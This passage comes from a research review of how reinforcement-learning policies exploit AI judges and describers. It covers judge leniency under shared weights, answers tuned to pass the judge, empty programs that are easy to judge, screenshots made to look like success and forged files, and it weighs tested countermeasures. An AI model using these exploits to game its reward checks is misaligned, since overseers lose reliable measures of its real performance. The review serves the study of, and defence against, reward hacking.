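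According to the paper, the objective rewards leniency as much as better answers. That is true of the full gradient, but an algorithm that trains only the answers doesn't follow the term that rewards leniency. The paper describes the unprotected run as optimising generator and verifier jointly on the verifier's own reward. If this included training the verdicts, the model was rewarded for saying "yes", and the collapse is unsurprising. If it trained only the answers, the leniency must have been a side effect of changing the weights that also produce the verdicts.

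A judge that approved everything would also stop the training rather than make the policy worse, because group relative policy optimisation, which these runs used, gives every answer an advantage of zero when all rewards are equal. The fall of 19 points therefore probably happened before the judge approved everything, while it still rejected some answers but for increasingly poor reasons.

### Shared errors or shared updates?

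One comparison helps separate the two causes. Dash and colleagues also used a copy of the starting policy as the judge. They say they train the judges in these comparisons only where they mention it, so this copy was frozen. It had the starting policy's errors, but updates to the policy couldn't make it more lenient.

| Judge | Judge's weights | Training steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
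| No training | – | 0 | 73.89% |
| Copy of the starting policy | Frozen | 200 | 73.83% |
| 20-billion-parameter outside judge | Frozen | 200 | 82.41% |
| 120-billion-parameter outside judge | Frozen | 200 | 84.00% |
| The policy itself, no safeguards | Shared | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy itself, best safeguards | Shared | 100 | 77.02% |

The frozen copy produced neither a gain nor a collapse. This suggests that the starting model's errors were enough to make its verdicts useless for training, and that the damage came from letting the judge change. Neither conclusion is certain. The outside judges were larger and better at following instructions, so the frozen copy may have failed because it was a weak judge, whether or not its errors matched the policy's. Testing an equally weak judge from another developer would settle that. The unprotected run was also twice as long, so the frozen copy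 might have done damage by step 400 too.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) applied the second of the two checks to a model that trained on its own verdicts. A four-billion-parameter model answered school maths problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and then learned to prefer those it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

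Zhou then had a frozen copy of the starting judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. Since about four in five answers were wrong, that change alone would raise the pass rate by about 19 points, most of the observed 22. In this experiment the policy mainly learned to write wrong answers that the original judge already accepted, and changes in the judge can have added little.

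The exploit also worked on judges that didn't share the policy's weights. A Llama judge that played no part in training accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's verdicts were not inflated in this way, so rewarding accepted answers caused the inflation.

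The setting made exploitation easy. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers to improve on. When the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the pass rate ended only 8.6 points above the true accuracy. The effect also varied by chance between runs. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

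### Keeping the judge strict

Dash and colleagues added three safeguards to the shared model. The first is to ask the judge each question several times and count an item as met only if at least three quarters of the verdicts are "yes", which means three out of three or six out of eight. An item that the judge approves 80% of the time then passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% with eight. An item it approves half the time passes about 13% of the time with three votes and 14% with eight. Eight votes therefore separate these items better than three, but extra votes don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

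The second safeguard trains the model as a judge on labelled examples. Some labels are known to be correct, and others come from the judge's own votes on the policy's latest answers. One of these answers is added to the training data as met if at least 75% of the votes are "yes", and as unmet if at most 37.5% are. These examples train the judge on the kind of answers it currently has to score, but they add no outside information. If the judge always wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, those answers enter the data with the wrong label.

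The third safeguard penalises approval itself. The full objective is

J_answers + λ_v J_verdicts − λ_p J_yes

where J_verdicts rewards the model for matching the labels, and J_yes is how often it says "yes" about selected items. Subtracting J_yes amounts to following the second term of the gradient backwards on those items. The selection takes every item with at least one "yes" vote from any answer that failed the checklist as a whole. As written, this rule also penalises correct approvals. If an answer has three bullet points about Paris but uses the word "travel", the correct "yes" votes for the first two requirements count against the model.

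That may be why a strong penalty did worse. With three votes and only the reliable labels, accuracy after 100 steps was 74.8% at λ_p = 0.5 and 75.6% at 0.1. Adding the examples the judge had labelled itself raised accuracy to 76.3%, and increasing the votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0%.

These differences are small. The benchmark has 541 prompts, so 0.75 points is about four prompts, and the researchers report the best learning rate for each setting. The gain over the starting policy is about three points, compared with 8.5 and 10 points with the outside judges after twice as many steps. The safeguarded runs were a quarter as long as the run that collapsed. They show that a model can improve for a while by training on its own verdicts, with help from reliable labels, but not that the safeguards would keep working for 400 steps.

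### Answers that are easy to judge

Sharing can also degrade the policy while the judge stays accurate. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Hidden tests decided whether each program was correct, and both roles earned their rewards from those tests. For each program in a pair, the judge gave a score v between 0 and 1, and the true label y was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Its reward was the average over the pair of

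1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

The cutoff is meant to stop the judge from scoring every program 0.5. Without it, a judge that did so would always earn half the maximum reward, although a judge that is right more than half the time would earn more on average by committing to a verdict.

Singh and colleagues call the other failure the "Empty Solution Loop". When both programs in a pair are wrong, the judge gets the most reward if they are obviously wrong. Empty programs are trivial to judge, so the joint reward can rise as the programs get worse. The generator gets no reward for an empty program, and its ordinary policy gradient doesn't reward it for being easy to judge, so any pressure toward empty programs has to come through the shared weights. On a hard problem, the tests may not counteract that pressure, because if every program in the group fails, they all have zero advantage.

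To block the loop, the researchers train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. A model that writes only empty programs then produces no pairs to judge. Some incentive remains, since an empty program next to a correct one is still an easy pair, but the model has to solve some problems to benefit.

After 150 steps under these rules, the shared model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt, depending on the benchmark, than a model trained only to write programs. Sharing weights is therefore not harmful in itself. The reward for writing programs came from tests, so the model could not raise it by changing its verdicts, but tasks that need a describer usually lack such tests.

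Spillover from judging to acting also appears in agents. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that both did tasks and reviewed a partner's work. Its task success rate was 80.8% when they left its task-solving steps out of the training and 86.7% when they included them.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors don't require training, or even identical weights. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared nine judges with 39 other models. They measured similarity as

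κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models choose the same answer, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 70% of the time agree 52% of the time. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is 0.5.

The nine judges decided whether written answers were correct without seeing the right ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). This may not be favouritism, because a judge that shares a false belief with the model it is judging will accept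 the answer whoever wrote it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Filtering a model's answers through its own verdicts improved accuracy less than filtering them through another model's. Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. The Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, so many of the remaining errors had already passed one check by the same weights.

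An earlier experiment suggests that the judge's input can matter more than its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times, using scores and advice from the same model, with its weights fixed. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last revision made the essays worse. But when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The researchers always used the same model in both roles, so they couldn't measure the effect of using a different judge.

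Evidence on whole trajectories is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared the verdicts of each of four judge models on its own agent's runs with the median verdict of the other three. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, Grok 4.20 found misconduct in its own runs 7.4 percentage points less often than the others did, GPT-5.5 6.5 points less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.5 points less often. Claude Opus 4.7 found it 1.5 points more often. The other judges may share the same errors, so their median verdict may also be wrong.

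Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, found no significant leniency when judges looked for errors in single steps by customer-service agents. In one pairing, agent and judge were the same Qwen model. The study covered only two model families and compared how often judges reported errors, so it can't rule out a modest bias. Its judges could read the tool outputs as well as the agent's words, and such evidence may reduce the influence of beliefs that judge and agent share. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, since it found comparatively low bias for checklist items about following instructions, which are easier to verify. On medical questions, Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own.

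### Describers that share the policy's weights

A describer that doesn't see the commanded goal can't collapse into answering "yes" for every attempt. If it output "the robot put the cup in the sink" every time, an exact matcher would reward the attempt only when that was the command. With 100 equally common commands, that would be 1% of attempts.

A shared model could also collapse in a subtler way, by learning to describe every attempt as complete, so that "moved the cup towards the sink" becomes "put the cup in the sink". Most commands name a finished result, and a failed attempt often shows which result the agent was after. Describing the attempt as complete would therefore raise the reward for any command whose purpose the attempt reveals, without the policy improving. The checklist experiments make this plausible, but they used a direct judge, and none of these studies tested it on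 a describer that isn't shown the goal.

Shared errors should carry over more easily. If an agent stops because it has misread an error message as a confirmation, the same model is likely to repeat the mistake when it describes the run. Hiding the goal doesn't prevent this. The essay experiment suggests that the describer should at least not see the agent's reasoning, because that reasoning would already contain the misreading.

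Shared weights could also affect the pairing problem, in which the policy and describer come to use the same wrong meaning for a command. A single model has only one set of associations for "sink", which might keep both roles close to the ordinary meaning or might let a mistaken meaning spread from one role to the other. Iron trains one model in both roles, so it would be a natural place to check for these effects.

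Researchers could detect growing leniency in a shared describer by having it describe the same few hundred failed attempts before and after training, then counting how many it describes as completed each time.

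## Countermeasures that have been tested

Warnings to judges, random camera angles, prompts tuned on demonstrations and stabilisers for shared weights don't cover every way of exploiting a describer. Researchers have tested six further measures, which change what the describer may answer, what evidence it receives, how it learns, or how its verdict becomes a reward. For three of them, a policy trained with the measure in place, so it had a chance to adapt. Researchers tested the other three on recorded attempts.

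### Letting the describer answer "nothing" or "unsure"

A model that labels a robot's behavior will usually name some action, even if the arm only moved by accident. Xu and colleagues address this in two steps. When at least two of eight attempts at an instruction fail, their system gives a vision-language model the video of one failure and a list of the objects in the scene. The model first checks whether the gripper touched anything. If it didn't, the model outputs "Nothing" and the system discards the attempt. Otherwise the model writes a short instruction that fits what happened. In the second step, the model scores all eight attempts against this new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for "unsure".

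The describer only supplies extra practice goals. The reward for the commanded goal still comes from the simulator or, on the real robot, from a human operator. If the describer wrongly reports "put the tape in the bowl", the policy learns something false about that instruction but gets no reward for the one it was given. The system also ignores the describer's output when the new instruction matches the commanded one. But the comparison disregards only capitals and punctuation, so if the command were "put the green container in the bowl", a false "place the green container in the bowl" would be accepted. This could happen because the describer's prompt includes the original instruction (with a warning that the robot may have done something else). A cap on the relabelled part of the training objective limits the damage from such errors.

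The policy trained with the describer in the loop, so this is a test under optimisation. On simulated tasks, relabelling took six training steps to reach the success rate that ordinary group relative policy optimisation reached in about 30. Removing any one of the "Nothing" option, the "unsure" option or the object list reduced the gain. Neither random rewards nor having the model score the attempts against the commanded instruction helped much. In one task, shuffling the new instructions among groups of attempts cut success from 94% to 0%, so the labels must have carried information.

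On a real robot arm, success at putting a green container in a bowl rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts with relabelling, compared with 22% without it. Each method had only one training run. In the simulated experiments, relabelling took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors. Some labels were still wrong. In one case, the describer reported that the robot had poured a wine bottle's contents into a bowl. Such mistakes can't have inflated the success rates, because the describer wasn't used to measure success.

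### A second model that looks for support

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies hindsight relabelling to recorded runs by web and tool-using agents. GPT-4o mini writes a goal that a failed run did achieve. To catch goals that claim too much, a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, then reads the run and must reject the goal unless the observations clearly support every claim in it.

Human annotators rated a sample of the accepted goals for web tasks. They found 5.9% invalid (10 of 169) without the second check, 4.4% when a single model did both jobs, and 2.9% (4 of 137) with two different models. The difference between the first and last figures could be due to chance. If the 137 goals are a subset of the 169, as the procedure suggests, the second model removed 6 invalid goals and 26 valid ones.

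The check raised the cost of labelling 3,000 runs from $1.78 to $2.98. A small Qwen model trained on the checked labels solved 26.5% of new web tasks, compared with 25.7% without the check.

One of Ding's examples shows that two models can accept the same mistake. An agent had to list which of its open issues on a software project had not been updated for 30 days. It opened a page with 11 issues, filtered them down to eight recent ones and reported that none were stale. The new goal was to list all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted this goal because the page had shown all 11 issues, although the agent's final answer mentioned only eight.

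If no goal passes both models, the published procedure can keep one that fell slightly short of the first model's confidence threshold, without checking it with the second model.

No policy earned a reward for passing this check. The closest thing to optimisation was two further rounds in which the newly trained model produced the failures to be labelled next. Success rose to 28.2%, and the share of runs with an accepted goal fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. The ratings of label quality aren't broken down by round, so they don't show whether the labels got worse.

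### Removing the agent's reasoning

*AgentBrew* deletes the agent's reasoning before a model infers the goal from the tool calls and the software's responses. This keeps false claims in the reasoning out of the label. The model's input still includes text that the agent typed into a document or a status field, because that text is part of a tool call.

Deletion takes almost no compute, but it takes context away from the describer, and in *Gaming the Judge* it made one judge miss more real successes.

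The benefit of removing the reasoning is hard to judge from the experiments. On tasks in the note-taking application Notion, a policy trained on inferred instructions solved 14.2%, compared with 7.1% for one trained on the original instructions. These percentages imply that the policies solved four and two tasks out of 28. The comparison also tests relabelling as a whole, so it doesn't show how much removing the reasoning contributed. All the training used recorded runs.

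*AgentBrew* has a second safeguard, which gives each step t a credit:

w(t) = log p(instruction | steps up to t) − log p(instruction | steps up to t − 1)

A step earns credit if it makes the inferred instruction easier to predict, and steps with more credit count more in training. The paper argues that a badly inferred instruction gives every step a low credit, so the run hardly affects the policy. Low credits were more common in runs whose instruction didn't fit. But the published formula, as written, cancels this protection because it divides the credits by the largest one in the same run and multiplies by 2. Credits of 0.1 and 0.05 therefore become weights of 2 and 1, just as credits of 10 and 5 do.

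The policy also trains on the reasoning that the describer didn't receive. If the agent wrote "the page is saved" after an error message, that claim can't affect the label, but the policy may still learn to write it.

### Checking files and settings

A screenshot often can't show whether a computer task is finished. For example, an agent that exports a slide as an image creates a file that may not be visible on the screen. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct judge that inspects the computer after the agent has stopped. The judge reads the instruction and the first and last screenshots, and lists the conditions that should now hold. It then checks each one by running commands, reading files or opening menus. The reward is the share of conditions that hold, and anything above 0.8 counts as success, so one condition may fail if there are six to ten, but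 none may fail if there are five or fewer.

Their benchmark, GUI-RewardBench, contains 321 recorded runs on a Linux desktop. In 192 of them the judge has to examine a file the agent produced, and in 89 it has to find a hidden setting. The table compares the inspecting judge with DistRL, the most accurate of four judges that saw only screenshots.

| Judge | Failures passed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|
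| DistRL, screenshots only | 9 of 150 (6.0%) | 59 of 171 (34.5%) |
| Inspecting judge, GPT-5.5 | 8 of 169 (4.7%) | 34 of 152 (22.4%) |
| Inspecting judge, Qwen3.6 | 16 of 164 (9.8%) | 32 of 157 (20.4%) |

Inspection mainly helped the judge recognise real successes. It made little difference to how often the judge mistook failures for successes, probably because the agents in these recordings had not trained against the judges and few of their failures looked convincing on screen. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well inspection stops a policy that has learned to make tasks look finished.

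The totals in the table differ because inspection can change the computer's state before a script determines the true outcome. The script counted 171 successes with the screenshot judges but 152 after GPT-5.5's inspections. Some of the difference may come from replaying the runs, but an inspector that can undo a correct result is still a risk. Inspection also used more tokens. GPT-5.5 took a median of 14,900 and a mean of 59,500 tokens per verdict with inspection, compared with about 3,000 from screenshots.

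Shi and colleagues also trained an agent on the inspecting judge's rewards, using Qwen3.6 as the judge. The agent solved 34.0% of the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, almost as many as an agent trained on hand-written checks (34.9%). This is good evidence that the judge can replace hand-written checks in a training run of that length. The comparison includes only final success rates, so it doesn't show whether false successes became more common during training.

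Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, train a small judge to decide when an inspection is worthwhile. The judge answers "success", "failure" or "uncertain". If it is uncertain, a frozen second model looks for the missing evidence through the interface, for at most two rounds. The judge's own training reward depends on whether it was right and whether it asked for an inspection:

| Verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
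|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time after an inspection, which gives it an average reward of 0.65. If it skips the inspection and is right with probability p, its average reward is 1.7p − 0.7, which is more than 0.65 when p is above about 0.79. The judge therefore learns to skip the inspection when the screenshots look convincing enough. This saves effort, but a policy that learns to produce convincing screenshots could escape inspection.

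On recorded desktop runs, the judge's verdicts matched the true outcome 82.0% of the time with up to two rounds of inspection and 74.1% without any. It used about half as many inspection tokens as GPT-5.4 in the same role. Wang and colleagues then trained an agent with the trained judge. With four tries per task, the agent solved 132 of 280 tasks at least once, compared with 123 before training and 128 after training with an untrained version of the judge.

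During that run, the judge requested an inspection in only 4.28% of cases, and 18.6% of its verdicts were wrong or unresolved. Missed successes and unresolved cases make up at most 5.0 points of that 18.6%, so at least 13.6% of all verdicts were false successes. The same calculation for the untrained judge gives at least 10.3%. The trained judge missed fewer successes but may have passed more failures, the error that matters more for exploitation.

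Forged files remain a problem even with inspection. An empty file passes if the only condition is that a file with the right name exists. Shi and colleagues report that most of their judge's remaining errors come from badly chosen conditions, such as conditions that are too literal or don't require the agent to have saved a change. A policy in training could exploit the same errors.

### Correcting for a known error rate

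Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, leave the judge alone and correct its reward. The judge looks at the last screenshot and returns r = 1 for success or r = 0 for failure. Let f be the share of failures it passes and m the share of successes it misses. The corrected reward is

(r − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 5% and m = 10%, the reward is 1.12 for a verdict of "success" and −0.06 for a verdict of "failure". Averaged over the judge's errors, the reward is 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure.

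This corrects the average but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. If the judge always accepts a cup held above the sink, the reward for holding it there is 1.12 every time, while real successes still average 1. With fixed f and m, the formula only shifts and stretches the reward, so it can't change which of two attempts earns more. Group relative policy optimisation would cancel the correction completely, because it rescales the rewards within each group.

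Sumyk and Kosovan used a different algorithm, PPO, and found that the correction helped. The table shows success rates for agents trained separately on each operating system.

| Reward | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdict | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The paper acknowledges that such a rescaling makes no difference to policy gradients in expectation, so the gains need another explanation. The larger rewards may have led to more effective updates. Discounting could also matter, because it shrinks the penalty for a failed attempt more the later the attempt ends, but leaves a reward of 0 unchanged. The published rates have no error bars, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

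The correction also requires human labels to estimate f and m. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks for this. They note that the error rates may change as the agent improves, and exploitation would change them a lot. If the policy adopts a habit that raises f from 5% to 61%, as in the earlier cup example, the old correction gives the average failure a reward of 0.66 instead of 0. Measuring f again wouldn't help, since the policy would then earn 1.34 each time it used the habit. Only a separate error rate for each kind of failure could lower the reward for the habit. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest separate rates for each type of task or application, but these would still average over different ways of failing.

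### Penalising errors when training the describer

Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, describe a set of models that label robot videos. They trained the captioner, which plays the part of a describer, with a reward that penalises factual errors:

2M / (R + M + F)

R is how much of a reference description the video supports, M is how much of that supported content the caption covers, and F is a penalty for demonstrably false statements. Suppose the reference is "place the red cup in the sink with the left hand". The action, the object, the place and the hand are worth one point each, and each error also counts as one point.

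| Caption | M | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "place the red cup in the sink with the left hand" | 4 | 0 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| "place the red cup in the sink" | 3 | 0 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| "place the red cup in the sink with the right hand" | 3 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

A caption that leaves out the hand scores higher than one that names the wrong hand. But a captioner that can't see which hand it was and guesses scores 0.875 on average, slightly more than one that leaves it out. With these weights, the penalty discourages guesses that are likely to be wrong, but not 50/50 guesses. An error would have to count for more than 1.4 points before guessing scored lower than leaving the hand out. An extra detail that nobody can show to be false isn't penalized.

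This captioner wouldn't be safe as the only source of a reward even if it scored perfectly, because its captions name the intended action, which "need not succeed". If a robot drops the cup beside the sink, a correct caption may still be "put the cup in the sink", and a matcher would reward the robot.

One countermeasure is to have a separate reward model judge success and failure. In 40 robot recordings, the reward model caught 53.3% of the failed half-second steps but also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. GPT-6 Astra caught none of the failed steps.

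Training the captioner required human annotators to write detailed reference descriptions. Leng and colleagues optimised the captioner but didn't train a robot policy against it. Their main results compare the finished captioner with other models, so they don't isolate the effect of the error penalty.

### Rejecting false successes without missing real ones

| Measure | What it addresses | Main result | Cost | Policy trained with it in place? |
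|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing" and "unsure" (Xu and colleagues) | Generous labels for idle or unclear motion | 56% success on a real robot, 22% without relabelling | 155 seconds per step on eight processors | Yes, but the describer doesn't score the commanded goal |
| Second model (Ding) | Descriptions that claim too much | Invalid labels down from 5.9% to 2.9% | 67% more for labelling, and some valid labels lost | No |
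| No reasoning (*AgentBrew*) | False claims in the agent's reasoning | Not isolated | Less context for the describer | No |
| Inspection (Shi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues) | False claims and misleading screenshots | Missed successes down from 34.5% to 22.4%, false successes from 6.0% to 4.7% | About five times the tokens in a typical case | Yes |
| Corrected reward (Sumyk and Kosovan) | The judge's average error | 5.1 points more success than with uncorrected verdicts | Human labels for calibration | Yes |
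| Error penalty (Leng and colleagues) | Invented details | Not isolated | Human reference descriptions | No |

Several of these measures make rewards harder to earn, sometimes too hard. WebRL, one of the screenshot judges in the test by Shi and colleagues, passed none of the 150 failures but recognised only one of the 171 successes. At that rate, a policy that succeeds in 2% of its attempts would earn one reward in about 8,500 attempts. *AgentBrew* reports that a judge used to filter the Notion runs rejected nearly all of them, and that the policy trained on the remainder solved no tasks.

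Yet at a 2% success rate, about three quarters of the attempts that the inspecting judge with GPT-5.5 rewards would still be failures.

Missed successes can also encourage exploitation, because they reduce the reward for doing the task. DistRL recognised 65.5% of real successes, so a habit that it accepted 70% of the time would be rewarded more often than doing the task. The inspecting judge with GPT-5.5 recognised 77.6%, so a habit with the same 70% acceptance rate would be rewarded less often. A stricter judge is therefore safer only if its rejection rate rises more for the habit than for real successes.

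An "unsure" answer avoids a forced choice, but rewarding it can encourage a policy to hide the outcome from the camera. Xu and colleagues set the reward to 0.5. If one attempt in a group of eight is unclear and the other seven fail, group normalisation gives the unclear attempt the same advantage a confirmed success would get, unless the training code drops the group because its average reward is so low. Setting the reward to 0 would remove this incentive, but successes that the camera can't see clearly would then earn nothing.
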